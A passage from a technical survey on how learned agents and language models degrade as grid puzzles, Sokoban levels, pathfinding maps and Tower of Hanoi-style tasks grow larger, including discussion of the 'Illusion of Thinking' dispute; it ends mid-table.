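The reason became clear in a later study of the same network. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that it stores its plan in an almost readable form. For each direction there are several maps of the board in its memory, which the paper calls path channels. A high number at some cell in a "right" map means that a box on that cell will be pushed right. The network builds a plan in four steps:

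1. It marks short stretches of path next to the boxes and the targets.
2. It extends each stretch by about one cell per convolution, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. It prefers to go straight and turns mainly when it can't continue.
3. Walls produce negative numbers, which spread back along a stretch that runs into them and erase it, so that another route can take over.
4. Where two directions compete for the same cell, the stronger one suppresses the other.

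To check that these maps matter, the researchers erased what the network's 59 path channels carried from one step to the next, and its success fell by 58 per cent. Erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels lowered success by 41 per cent, while erasing the 37 channels that are not path channels lowered it by only 10.5 per cent.

On large boards, the network's signals fade as a path gets longer, and its plan can't extend beyond 10 to 15 cells. The network was trained on 10 by 10 boards, which never required stronger signals. When the researchers multiplied the weights that update its memory by 1.2, it solved zigzag levels up to 25 by 25. The original network solved another kind of level at 20 by 20 but not at 30 by 30, while the adjusted network solved it up to 40 by 40. Changing the suspected limit therefore moved the drop in performance to larger boards. Multiplying the weights by 1.4 could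 make the plan chaotic or leave it stuck on a wrong path.

The account also explains one way the agent can miss the optimum. The network usually picks the shorter route because that route connects first, not because it compares the lengths of complete routes. When the researchers started it with a 13-step and a 7-step route already drawn, each two cells short of the target, it chose the longer one. Regret from this cause would depend on a level's geometry as well as its size.

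Performance fell much less on larger boards with a different design. *Symbolic Relational Deep Reinforcement Learning based on Graph Neural Networks* (Janisch, Pevný and Lisý, 2021) trained an agent on 10 by 10 levels with four boxes. The agent solved 96 per cent of new levels of that kind and 89 per cent of random 15 by 15 levels with five boxes. But it chose only which box to push and in which direction, while a separate planner moved the player into position. This shortens the plans the network has to make, so the result isn't directly comparable with DRC's.

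### Recurrence and depth at equal compute

DRC differs from feed-forward networks in several ways, so comparing them doesn't show how much of its success comes from its memory. *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2026) compared similar Sokoban networks with and without memory between moves. All used about the same computation per move, so networks with fewer layers had wider layers or more units working in parallel. The table gives the share of ordinary four-box levels solved after 50 million training steps, averaged over three training runs.

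| Layers | Small budget, memory | Small budget, no memory | Large budget, memory | Large budget, no memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.0% | 3.2% | 96.2% | 4.6% |
| 2 | 91.9% | 30.5% | 98.5% | 52.9% |
| 4 | 92.7% | 59.6% | 98.7% | 78.5% |
| 8 | 86.1% | 74.6% | 95.7% | 92.0% |
| 16 | 79.0% | 73.2% | 88.6% | 93.0% |

A network without memory needs many layers because it has to compute its plan from scratch before every move, while one with memory can continue from where it stopped. The median solution length of DRC's training levels is 30 moves, over which a four-layer network with memory performs 120 layer updates in sequence. Anokhin and colleagues saw this effect in the plans they extracted. A two-layer network started with less complete plans than a four-layer one but caught up within a few moves.

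Comparing architectures at a single depth can therefore rank them in the wrong order. At 16 layers and the large budget, the network without memory leads by more than 4 points, but the network with memory leads by almost 6 when each design uses its best depth.

The study used one set of levels, so it doesn't show how the gap changes with difficulty. Memory should help most when easy moves come before hard ones. On a level where the first push is decisive, the network has little time to catch up unless it waits or walks in circles.

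### More blocks to put in place

In BlockWorld, an agent rearranges stacks of labelled blocks until each block is in its goal position, so adding a block also adds a goal. Finding a solution is easy, but finding the shortest one is hard in the same way as the travelling salesman problem.

Janisch and colleagues represented the blocks as points in a graph and applied the same network weights to every point, so one network could handle any number of blocks. They trained it on problems with five blocks and tested the best of eight training runs on 1,000 problems at each size. They measured optimality as success weighted by path length, with length counted in block moves.

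| Blocks | Solved | Optimality |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | About 99% |
| 10 | 98% | 87% |
| 20 | 78% | Not computed |
| 30 | 54% | Not computed |

At ten blocks, the agent still solved nearly every problem but was already wasting moves, which the success rate alone would not have shown. Finding the optimum for more than ten blocks would have taken too much computation.

A tester could still bound the optimal number of moves. A block is misplaced if it, or any block below it, isn't where the goal requires. Every misplaced block must move at least once, and none needs to move more than twice, once to the ground and once to its final position. For a problem of any size, the optimum therefore lies between the number of misplaced blocks and twice that number.

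By this bound, five blocks never need more than 10 moves and 30 blocks never need more than 60, but the limit was 100 moves throughout. The agent had at least ten times the moves it needed at five blocks, and may have had only 1.7 times as many at 30. Some of the decline may come from this tighter limit. Even so, the simple method of putting every misplaced block on the ground and then building the goal would have solved every 30-block problem in time, while the agent solved just over half.

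When Janisch and colleagues trained an agent directly on ten blocks, it learned nothing useful, but the agent trained on five blocks solved 98 per cent of ten-block problems. A sweep that trains a new agent at each size would therefore have put the limit below ten blocks.

More objects don't always make a task harder for a trained agent. In another task from the same paper, computers in a network fail at random, more often when the computers they depend on are down, and the agent decides which to restart. An agent trained on 10 computers did almost as well on 160 as agents trained on 160. The choice of which computer to restart depends mostly on its neighbours, and the task doesn't require a long plan.

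### More agents on one map

In multi-agent pathfinding, each agent has its own start and goal, and no two agents may occupy the same cell or swap places. The usual measure of quality is the sum of costs, the total steps all agents take before they stop at their goals for good.

The exact optimum soon becomes impossible to compute as the number of agents grows. Each agent can move in four directions or wait, so 32 agents have up to $5^{32}$, or about 23 billion trillion, joint moves at every step. Researchers therefore often compare learned policies with LaCAM, the fast planner behind the strongest warehouse solver described earlier. As Jain, Okumura and colleagues (2025) explain in *Graph Attention-Guided Search for Dense Multi-Agent Pathfinding*, LaCAM chooses the agents' next positions using PIBT, a simple rule that moves each agent toward its goal and settles conflicts by priority. PIBT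 looks only one step ahead, so LaCAM's first solution can be far from optimal. A version called LaCAM* keeps improving its solution and would eventually reach the optimum, but testers have to stop it after a few seconds or minutes.

LaCAM* may not find the optimal solution within its time limit, so the ratio of a policy's cost to that of LaCAM* can understate how far the policy is from optimal, probably most on crowded maps. The ratio can even fall below 1. Jain and colleagues guided LaCAM with a neural network and got better solutions in dense settings than lacam3, a leading search planner of the same family, so those lacam3 solutions can't have been optimal.

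The policy may also have been trained to imitate the reference. Jain and colleagues, for example, trained their network to imitate lacam3. A network that copied lacam3 perfectly would have a ratio of 1 at every number of agents, even if lacam3's solutions got worse as agents were added.

The range of training data also affects the curve. The network first learned from 21,000 problems with 16 to 32 agents on maps of 17 to 21 cells a side, then trained further on the map where it would be used, with 32 to 80 agents. After that second stage, a test with 80 agents no longer measured extrapolation. MAPF-GPT, another policy that learns by imitation, used 3.75 million training problems.

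#### When the reference gets worse faster than the policy

Results for 10,000 agents show how much the choice of reference matters. *Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Lifelong Multi-Agent Path Finding with Shared Spatial Fields* (Choe, 2026) studies a version in which each agent gets a new goal whenever it reaches one, so the score is the number of goals reached per step. The table compares four methods on random maps. Follower is an older learned policy, and WPPL and LLLG are planners that don't use learning.

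| Method | 10% obstacles | 20% obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Choe's policy | 54.2 | 47.5 |
| LLLG | 54.8 | 45.9 |
| WPPL | 53.5 | 34.3 |
| Follower | 40.3 | 26.5 |

Follower's score falls from 74 to 56 per cent of the best result on each map as obstacles increase from 10 to 20 per cent. Measured against WPPL alone, the drop doesn't appear, because Follower scores 75 per cent on the first map and 77 per cent on the second. WPPL comes within 3 per cent of the best method at 10 per cent obstacles but is further behind at 20 per cent. Testers should therefore run several strong planners at every setting and use the best result as the reference, though it may still be below the optimum.

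Choe trained the policy on small maps with roughly a hundred agents and used it unchanged on much larger maps with 10,000. It matched or beat the strongest existing methods on most of the six maps and came within about 1 per cent of them on the rest. On small random maps with 8 to 64 agents, similar policies reached 95 to 99 per cent of the score of RHCR, a planner that repeatedly solves the next stretch of the problem. The policy may have held up with a hundred times more agents partly because each agent gets precomputed distances to its goal, so the network only has to handle traffic over the next four steps.

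### Longer plans, interactions and unfamiliar inputs

The zigzag levels are the clearest case of performance declining as plans get longer, because the route was simple and only its length grew. Strengthening the network's signals changed the limit on plan length. But the decline was also due to a mismatch with the training data, which had never required plans that long.

Interactions between boxes probably account for much of DRC(1,1)'s loss with seven boxes. The board stayed the same size, and the loss was far greater than a constant error rate per box would cause. Even DRC(3,3) occasionally fails this way with four boxes. Taufeeque and colleagues show a level where it keeps pushing one of two boxes off a target to make room for the other. With many agents, crowding seems to matter more than their number. In the POGEMA results described earlier, the simple planner solved more maps when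 the maps were larger but still held 32 agents.

A tester can separate these causes by changing how the extra objects affect the task. In Sokoban, extra boxes that already stand on targets, out of the way, make the input unfamiliar without lengthening the plan. Extra boxes in separate rooms, each with its own target, lengthen the plan without letting the boxes block each other. If an agent handles both cases but fails when the same number of boxes share one room, interactions between the boxes are the likely cause.

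## Language-model agents in grid worlds

The networks in the last two sections learned their task by training on it. A language model instead gets a description of the task in its prompt and plays without further training. Arghal and colleagues measured how the performance of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B changes with the size and obstacle density of a grid.

### GPT-OSS-20B on fully visible grids

Before every move, the model receives the rules, an instruction to use the fewest possible steps, and a text picture of the whole grid. A hash sign stands for a wall, an underscore for an open cell, and the letters A and G for the agent and the goal. Numbers along the edges label the rows and columns. The model reasons and then outputs one move, which a program carries out before sending back the new picture. The prompt doesn't list earlier moves, so the model has to plan its route again each time.

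The model attempted each of the sweep's 300 grids ten times. The tables show its per-action accuracy by size, averaged over density, and by density, averaged over size.

| Cells a side | 7 | 9 | 11 | 13 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 97.3% | 95.2% | 84.1% | 79.4% | 78.7% |

| Obstacle density | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 100% | 94.5% | 88.9% | 87.3% | 84.4% | 66.6% |

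Accuracy falls with each increase in density. The last increase, which removes the remaining loops, lowers it by 17.8 points, more than all the earlier increases together. A random move is right more often on an open floor than in a maze, but that difference is too small to explain the fall in accuracy, so the model must make more real mistakes in the maze. An agent that guessed on 45 per cent of its moves would score about 67 per cent in a loop-free maze and between 67 and 78 per cent on an open floor, not 100.

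The small drop from 13 to 15 cells a side is probably within the noise. There are 60 grids of each size, so if accuracy varies between grids with a standard deviation of 15 points, each average has a standard error of about 2 points.

These averages also imply that many attempts failed. The step limit was 1.5 times the optimal path length, so an agent that never walks into a wall needs an accuracy of at least 83 per cent to reach the goal. If failed attempts ended, on average, no farther from the goal than they began, at most about half the attempts in loop-free mazes succeeded.

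Accuracy also fell roughly linearly as the distance to the goal grew to 20 steps, and became erratic beyond that. This partly reflects the type of grid, because only large grids with many walls can have cells 40 steps from the goal.

Arghal and colleagues also measured the entropy of the model's choices. In a state $s$, this is

$$H(s) = -\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\log \pi(a \mid s),$$

which is 0 if the model always makes the same move there and highest if it makes all four equally often. Entropy rose with size and density, as did the divergence from the optimal policy. Ties between good moves can't have caused the rise with density. A perfect agent can vary its moves on an open floor, where two are often equally good, but not in a loop-free maze, so ties alone would make its entropy fall.

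All these results come from the model's "low" reasoning setting. The researchers chose it because the model often failed to finish reasoning about large, dense grids, even with 10,000 tokens. More reasoning might have changed performance most on those grids, where they couldn't test it.

The decline is consistent with an agent that is trying to reach the goal but finds some grids too hard. It doesn't rule out other explanations, which the same paper examines with key-and-door tests and readouts of the model's internal maps.

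### Mirrored and rotated grids

A model might do badly on some grids because of their orientation rather than their difficulty. To check this, Arghal and colleagues changed each of the 300 grids in four ways, by reflecting it, rotating it by 90 degrees, transposing it (turning rows into columns) or swapping the start and the goal. All four changes leave the size, density and optimal path length the same.

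None of the four changes to the grids made a significant difference to success or accuracy in a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which checked whether the differences between each grid and its changed version tended to go in one direction. The p-values for accuracy ranged from 0.18 to 0.84, where a p-value is the chance of a result at least this lopsided if the change has no effect.

This is weaker than showing that performance was equal. If the differences in accuracy within pairs have a standard deviation of 15 points, the standard error with 300 pairs is about 0.9 points, so the test would usually miss a true difference of 1 point. To show equality for practical purposes, a tester has to choose a margin in advance, such as 2 points either way, and check that the whole confidence interval lies inside it.

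The test can also miss a large bias. For example, an agent might do badly whenever the goal is to its left. If the generator places starts and goals at random, about half the goals are on the left. Reflection makes those grids easier for the agent and the other half harder, so the differences cancel out and the test detects no bias. It would help to ignore the sign of each difference and check whether the agent's performance differs more between a grid and its mirror image than between two sets of attempts at the same grid.

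### Hidden maps

Arghal and colleagues had also planned a sweep with hidden maps. The agent could see three cells in each direction unless a wall blocked the view, and every cell it had seen stayed visible. The prompt included the agent's past moves and the whole conversation.

GPT-OSS-20B walked into walls, backtracked for no reason and headed for dead ends it had already found. A higher reasoning setting didn't help, and neither did adding the model's earlier reasoning to the prompt. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a frontier model at the time, avoided the walls but made the other two mistakes. Both models reasoned about the next step from the current position and rarely about where they had been. The researchers abandoned the sweep and gave no success rates, so we can't tell how much worse the models did than on visible maps, or whether the gap grew with size.

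Other models have done better on hidden maps. Sandfuchs, Melchert and Frochte (2026), in *LLMs for Text-Based Exploration and Navigation under Partial Observability*, tested nine models on three fixed layouts of 19 by 21 cells. The agent saw a 5 by 5 window around itself, knew where the goal was, and had at most 400 steps to reach it. The table gives the average number of steps in successful runs when the prompt contained no examples.

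| | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest route on the full map | 26 | 25 | 24 |
| GPT-5 | 26 | 48 | 32 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 29 | 52 | 43 |
| GPT-5-mini | 60 | Never arrived | 56 |

These three models reached the goal in every run, apart from GPT-5-mini's failures on the medium layout. Most of the other six failed on most layouts, and several did worse than random moves, which succeeded in 3 to 8 per cent of runs.

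The two studies may describe the same behaviour. An agent that backtracks needlessly can still arrive within 400 steps by a route twice as long as the shortest. Some of that extra length is unavoidable, because an exploring agent cannot know the shortest route in advance. Sandfuchs and colleagues also prompted the model differently, showing it only the current and previous maps because they had found that longer histories led to loops. Arghal and colleagues supplied the full history.

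Sandfuchs and colleagues also found that models tended to go up and right, and that some got stuck in corners for more than 100 steps. The reflection test could miss this kind of bias. A perfect record over 13 runs on a single layout is compatible with a true success rate of about 79 per cent on that layout, and is weak evidence about other layouts.

Showing the model a map probably helps a great deal. In *AGI Maze as a Benchmark Framework for World-Modeling Agents* (2026), the model gets no map, only a record of its actions and their results. GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and MiniMax M2.7 did no better than a random walk on mazes of 5 by 4 cells or larger. With a map, GPT-5 Mini reached the goal in every run on two of Sandfuchs and colleagues' much larger layouts, though the mazes in the two studies also differ in other ways.

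### Newer models

Current models are close to perfect on small visible mazes. *Lost in the Grid* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-6.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash on 225 mazes with shortest routes of 2 to 17 moves. When the models could make up to three moves at a time, seeing the new board as text after each turn, GPT-6.1 solved 96.4 per cent of the mazes and Gemini 3.8 Flash solved all of them. When they had to write out the whole route at once, GPT-6.1 solved 82.2 per cent and Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 98.7 per cent.

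We can't place these figures on GPT-OSS-20B's curve. The boards were at most 10 cells a side, including the outer wall. The step limit was three times the shortest route, twice as generous as Arghal and colleagues' limit. A sweep for current models would need much larger mazes to show a decline.

A grid-world test could also use a harder game such as Sokoban, where the agent can't always undo a mistake as it can in a maze by walking back. On Sokoban boards given as text, GPT-6.1's success at writing a full solution fell from 77.3 per cent with one box to 53.3 per cent with three. Seeing the board again every few moves helped, but 131 of the two models' 140 failures in that setting ended with a push that made the level unsolvable.

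GPT-5.1-Thinking's failures on hidden maps probably don't reflect what current models can do either. By November 2026, the leading models were matching or beating the human baseline in ARC-AGI-3, where the player has to discover the rules as well as the solution.

Older models did far worse at writing out whole routes. *Lost in Aggregation* (Jiang, Luo and Meng, 2026) tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.3-70B on loop-free mazes of 3 by 3 to 30 by 30 rooms. Their success rate was close to zero once mazes reached 10 by 10 rooms, or 21 cells a side counting walls. In much larger mazes, the models still correctly answered 30 to 75 per cent of single questions, such as which way to turn at a junction. The researchers conclude that the models have the separate skills but can't combine them over a long route.

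A simpler explanation is that errors add up. A model that picks the right branch 75 per cent of the time would get through ten junctions without a mistake in only 6 per cent of attempts. Guessing would score 25 or 50 per cent on these questions, so the lower scores show little skill. The first mistake was a wrong branch in 59 per cent of failures, a misread wall or opening in 39 per cent, and an error about the general direction of the goal in 1 per cent.

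### Solution length in the 8-puzzle

Puzzles that take more moves to solve optimally aren't always harder for a language model. The 8-puzzle is a 3 by 3 board with eight numbered tiles and one gap, and the player slides tiles into the gap until the numbers are in order. Schepanowski and Ling (2025), in *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models*, tested four models on 50 puzzles without letting them write code. They sorted the puzzles into five groups of ten by the fewest moves needed to solve them, so that each group represented about a fifth of all solvable positions.

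GPT-5-Thinking did best, solving 30 per cent of the puzzles with a prompt that demonstrated a simple search and 8 per cent with the rules alone. Every model struggled with the longest puzzles, but success didn't fall steadily as puzzles got longer. With the search prompt, GPT-5-Thinking did as well in two of the middle length groups as in a group of shorter puzzles. With worked examples, GPT-5-mini solved none of the puzzles in the two shortest groups but 10 per cent of those in the middle group.

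Each group has ten puzzles, so that 10 per cent is a single puzzle. Even if the agent's true success rates were 50 per cent on the easier group and 30 per cent on the harder one, it would score at least as well on the harder group about a quarter of the time.

The groups also differ less in solution length than they appear to. Nearly three-quarters of the 181,440 solvable positions need between 20 and 26 moves, so the three middle groups run only from about 20 to 24 moves. If a single error meant failure and errors were equally likely at every move, a model that solved 30 per cent of 20-move puzzles would solve 24 per cent of 24-move puzzles, a difference of less than one puzzle in ten. The study therefore couldn't have shown a steady decline across the middle groups even if there was one.

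Solution length may be a poor measure of difficulty because it counts the moves in the best solution but doesn't reflect how hard that solution is to find. A puzzle in which nearly every good move brings a tile closer to its place is easier than one with an equally long solution that requires moving tiles away first. Dividing the number of positions a standard search examines by the solution length would capture some of this difference, as it does for routes on game maps.

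Schepanowski and Ling then gave the models a list of legal moves and asked for one move at a time. No model solved any puzzle. Every GPT-5-Thinking attempt ended because the model returned to an earlier position. Schepanowski and Ling attribute this to weak planning, but the set-up also made loops hard to avoid, because the model saw only the current board and its previous move. A player that sometimes makes mistakes needs a record of the positions it has already visited, even though a perfect player does not.

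### How the tester writes down the grid

The same grid can be easy or hard for a model depending on how the tester presents it. In *Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used perplexity to measure how unfamiliar text grids are to a small language model. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options for each token. It was 164 for Sokoban boards, although each cell has only seven possible values. Adding the coordinates of the player, boxes and goals reduced it to 20.

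Adding coordinates also helped GPT-OSS-20B, the model in Arghal and colleagues' sweep. Its success rate rose from 45.8 to 55.1 per cent on Sokoban and from 68.8 to 73.3 per cent on FrozenLake, another grid game. In the sweep, Arghal and colleagues numbered the rows and columns but left the model to find the agent and the goal. Listing the coordinates of both might therefore have raised the model's accuracy there, possibly by more on large grids, where there is more text to search.

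Explicit descriptions also worked better in two other studies. Jiang and colleagues got the best results by listing the coordinates of the open cells, which beat a description in words, a character map and an image. *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?* (2026) found that lists of connected cells worked much better than character grids on mazes from 5 by 5 to 9 by 9.

When maps are shown as images, increasing their size can end up testing how well the model counts cells. Zhang and colleagues asked the small model Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking for the row and column of a marked cell. It was right 40 per cent of the time on 6 by 6 boards and 9 per cent on 12 by 12 boards. Printing row and column numbers beside the image raised its success at writing out whole maze routes from 13.8 to 38.7 per cent. When the maze was given as text, its success rate was 48.9 per cent.

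The token limit can also affect the performance curve. *From Pixels to BFS* (2026) reports that models solve maze images by turning them into text grids and listing possible paths step by step, and that they give up when the path is too long for the token limit. A drop in performance at some maze size may therefore be due only to that limit.

### How far one model's curve generalises

GPT-OSS-20B's curve is a poor guide to other language models, because closely related models can behave very differently. Zhang and colleagues tested two versions of Qwen3-VL-8B with the same architecture but different final training. When the models received the mazes as text and regularly saw the updated board, the version trained to reason before answering solved 84.4 per cent of the mazes, while the other version solved 5.8 per cent.

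Which levels are hardest can also depend on the model. On Sandfuchs and colleagues' hard layout, GPT-5-mini reached the goal in every run and DeepSeek-R1 in 30 per cent of runs, but neither ever reached it on the medium layout. Llama-3.3-70B reached it in every run on the easy layout but never on the medium or hard one.

Arghal and colleagues tested one model, with one prompt and one reasoning setting, in 3,000 attempts. More attempts with the same model would narrow the error bars on its curve, but they couldn't show whether other models' accuracy also drops most sharply in loop-free mazes. Running several models on the same grids, with fewer attempts per grid, would be a better way to test that.

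## The dispute over sudden collapse on larger puzzles

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple reported in *The Illusion of Thinking* that language models trained to reason before answering stop solving some puzzles once the puzzles reach a certain size. They called this a collapse and concluded that such models have basic limits in how they reason. Critics replied that some of the puzzles required very long answers and that others had no solution. Later studies changed the tests in ways that help separate these explanations.

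### The four puzzles

Each puzzle has one main difficulty parameter, $n$:

- In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of $n$ disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes $2^n-1$ moves.
- In Checker Jumping, $n$ red and $n$ blue checkers stand on either side of an empty cell and have to swap sides. A checker can slide forward into the empty cell or jump over one checker of the other colour. The solution takes $(n+1)^2-1$ moves.
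- In River Crossing, $n$ actors and their $n$ agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too.
- Blocks World is the block-stacking task described earlier. Here the $n$ blocks start in two stacks and must end in one.

Shojaee and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its thinking mode, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, which is built on the same base model but doesn't reason at length before answering. Each model attempted every puzzle size 25 times, with up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. The model had to write out the complete list of moves, and one illegal move meant failure. Any legal solution passed, however long, so the study measured success rate rather than the shortfall from the optimum.

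On the smallest puzzles, the models without extended reasoning matched or beat the reasoning models and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles. On the largest ones, every model's success rate fell to about zero. DeepSeek-R1 reached that point at nine disks in the Tower of Hanoi. Reasoning models mostly failed River Crossing once there were three pairs (11 crossings) and Checker Jumping once there were four checkers of each colour (24 moves).

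As the puzzles grew, the models also used more thinking tokens at first, but then fewer as their success rate approached zero, although most of the token budget was still unused. This drop was clearest in OpenAI's o3-mini and weaker in Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When the prompt included a solution algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping, the models still failed at about the same sizes.

### How sudden the drop was

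DeepSeek-R1 succeeded in 18.2 per cent of attempts at eight disks and almost none at nine. Eight disks take 255 moves, so an error rate of 0.67 per cent per move would produce the first figure. Nine disks take 511 moves, so the same error rate would give a success rate of about 3 per cent and a 43 per cent chance that 25 attempts all fail. The drop is therefore not evidence that the model's reasoning changed between eight and nine disks.

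The number of moves can't explain the differences between puzzles. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but it failed the 11-move River Crossing puzzle, making its first error as early as move 4. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the web contains few examples of larger River Crossing puzzles, so the models may have seen few of them in training.

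They also found it inconsistent that Claude sometimes made an error before move 50 with 12 disks but made more than 100 correct moves with 10. Single attempts can easily differ this much by chance. A model with a 1 per cent error rate per move makes its first error within 50 moves in 39 per cent of attempts, and makes no error in the first 100 moves in 37 per cent. Averages over 25 attempts would vary much less, so a large difference between averages would be harder to explain by chance.

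All 25 attempts at a given size used the same puzzle, with the same starting position and goal. This matters little for the Tower of Hanoi, because the standard puzzle has only one starting position. But in Blocks World, the same number of blocks can be arranged in many ways, and the study tested only one pattern.

### Did the answers get too long?

The best-known reply is *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment dated 10 June 2025 in which Lawsen (2025) credits the language model Claude Opus with most of the writing. In *Bluesky Thread*, Kellogg (2025) quotes a later post in which Lawsen says the comment was meant as satire. Kellogg also calls it a joke, but adds that it identified real problems with the Apple study. Its arguments are easy to check, regardless of the intent behind it.

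The first argument is that long solutions exceed the number of tokens a model can write, or thinks it can write. Lawsen estimates ten tokens per move, which gives these lengths for the Tower of Hanoi:

| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the final list | Share of the 64,000-token budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 4% |
| 9 | 511 | 5,110 | 8% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 64% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 128% |

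The actual limit therefore can't explain failures at eight or nine disks. An earlier version of the comment put the limit at six or seven disks because it assumed models rewrite the whole list of moves at every step, but readers pointed out that they don't. The corrected version puts the limit at 12 to 13 disks and argues that models stop early because they misjudge how much they can write. As evidence, it quotes a model that stopped a list partway "to avoid making this too long".

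Shojaee and colleagues replied in a revised paper that the errors come too early for this explanation. If a model cut its list short to save space, the moves it did list should be correct. But with eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 or 50 of 255. This is good evidence against a simple length limit, though a model might also make more errors from the start when the puzzle requires a long answer. The researchers also excluded answers in the wrong format, which may have removed some that described the pattern instead of listing the moves. The revised paper drops puzzles with more than 12 disks.

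Other critics blamed the collapse on the randomness with which models choose each token. The researchers reran DeepSeek-R1 without this randomness, and it failed the Tower of Hanoi from eight disks up instead of nine. In Blocks World, it failed from four blocks up. With randomness, it had solved four-block puzzles in 44.1 per cent of attempts and didn't collapse until 30 blocks.

The rerun shows that randomness isn't the only source of errors, but it doesn't rule out solution length as a cause. A model run without randomness can still make a mistake at any step, and a longer solution has more steps. It also gives essentially the same answer every time, so the result for each puzzle size depends on a single answer.

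### The puzzles that had no solution

Lawsen's second argument is correct. River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds three people, yet the original study included such puzzles and scored every answer to them as a failure. Running a reference solver would have revealed this. The 12 people in six pairs and the boat can be placed on two banks in only 8,192 ways, and breadth-first search can check them all in a fraction of a second.

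The revised paper keeps only puzzles with fewer than six pairs. It argues that the main result still stands because most of the models already failed on puzzles with three pairs, which can be solved.

Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had no such trouble in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025), which tested it only on solvable versions, with boats for two to four people and ten attempts at each setting. The model easily solved the puzzles with two-person boats, including the one with three pairs, and reliably solved a puzzle with 100 pairs and a four-person boat.

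The 100-pair puzzle is long but easy. Two pairs cross together and one pair brings the boat back to fetch the next, so no actor is ever separated from their agent. Repeating this until everyone is across takes 197 crossings, and the player never has to choose between alternatives.

The hardest setting was five pairs with a three-person boat, the most pairs that such a boat can carry across. It has very few valid solutions, and Gemini succeeded least often there while using the most tokens. Random grids should likewise be hardest near the density at which routes disappear. As the number of pairs increases, success can therefore rise, fall or stay constant, depending on the size of the boat.

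### Knowing the method and carrying it out

Lawsen also asked several models to write a program that prints the solution for 15 disks instead of listing the moves themselves. Lawsen reports "very high accuracy" in under 5,000 tokens, whereas the full list has 32,767 moves. Lawsen gives no exact figures and acknowledges that there were too few trials for a reliable estimate.

The test shows that the models can state the algorithm. This doesn't contradict the Apple result, in which models failed even when given the algorithm. A model may state a method correctly and still make a mistake when applying it hundreds of times. Shojaee and colleagues don't allow programs because they want to test whether models can carry out the steps themselves. A program is the better answer for someone who only needs the puzzle solved.

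The Apple prompt for Checker Jumping was a poor test of carrying out steps. Its pseudocode tries every legal move and backtracks at dead ends, so following it by hand still requires the whole search and hardly reduces the work. The Tower of Hanoi pseudocode, by contrast, determines every move.

Lawsen raises another mismatch in Blocks World, where the original prompt asked for the shortest solution but the checker accepted any legal one. Models may have spent effort searching for a shortest solution, which is much harder and earned no extra credit. The revised paper's prompt no longer asks for the shortest solution.

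### One move at a time

Asking for shorter answers did not stop Gemini 2.5 Pro from failing on larger Tower of Hanoi puzzles. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked it for only a few moves per prompt, with each new prompt starting from the position it had reached. They made ten attempts at each size from three to ten disks, and the model still failed consistently from about eight disks. Splitting the answer removes the length limit, but the model still has to get all 255 moves right to solve the eight-disk puzzle.

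The study also replicated the finding about effort. Total token use is a misleading measure because an attempt that fails in the first prompt uses few tokens. Tokens per prompt avoid this problem, and they also rose with the number of disks, then fell once the model began to fail.

The result changed when two copies of the model took turns and could see each other's moves. They struggled with as few as four disks but kept using many tokens, so failure does not always come with lower effort. In most attempts, they made legal moves back and forth without reaching the goal.

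In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, Su, Marques and colleagues (2025) let a program keep track of the disks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1, both without extended reasoning, chose one move at a time. The program blocked illegal moves and returned the new position, and the prompt included all earlier moves. The models' success rate still collapsed, and it did so with fewer disks than when the same models wrote out the whole solution at once.

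The models got stuck in loops. With eight disks, they repeated a sequence they had already tried from the same position about 40 per cent of the time. As disks were added, their moves diverged further from both the optimal policy and random play. This fits a model that follows a fixed habit, which works on small puzzles but fails on large ones. But the study ran each model only once per size, so chance could account for some of the differences.

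Writing out the whole solution may have been easier because the standard solution is common on the web, and a model can partly recall it. In the interactive version, a single mistake puts the model in a position that the standard solution never passes through, and it then has to find its own way back.

### A few hard steps

The errors that make models fail on long puzzles may be spread unevenly over the moves. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) gave models the best strategy for each puzzle and asked them to carry it out without tools. In one version, each move was a separate call in which the model saw only the current position and had to give the next move and the resulting position. This kept earlier mistakes and long histories from distracting the model.

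In the Tower of Hanoi, OpenAI's o4-mini had a similar, low error rate throughout, at most 8 per cent per step with up to 12 disks. In Checker Jumping, it made almost no errors on most steps, but with 12 or more checkers of each colour, it was wrong more than half the time on a few steps.

Voting corrects the first kind of error but not the second. Suppose a model gives the right move with probability $p$ and otherwise always gives the same wrong one. If it answers repeatedly until one move is three votes ahead, the right move wins with probability

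$$\frac{p^3}{p^3+(1-p)^3}.$$

This is 99.9 per cent for $p=0.92$ but only 23 per cent for $p=0.4$, where voting makes the step less reliable than a single answer.

When the model's answers disagree, Pushkin and Abbé's method, LEAD, has the model plan eight moves from the current position and from the one before it. The votes then come from these longer plans. A wrong move is more likely to show up as a mistake when the model has to continue from it. The table gives success rates for GPT-5.2 at its low reasoning setting.

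| Checkers of each colour | Moves | One answer per move | Voting on each move | LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
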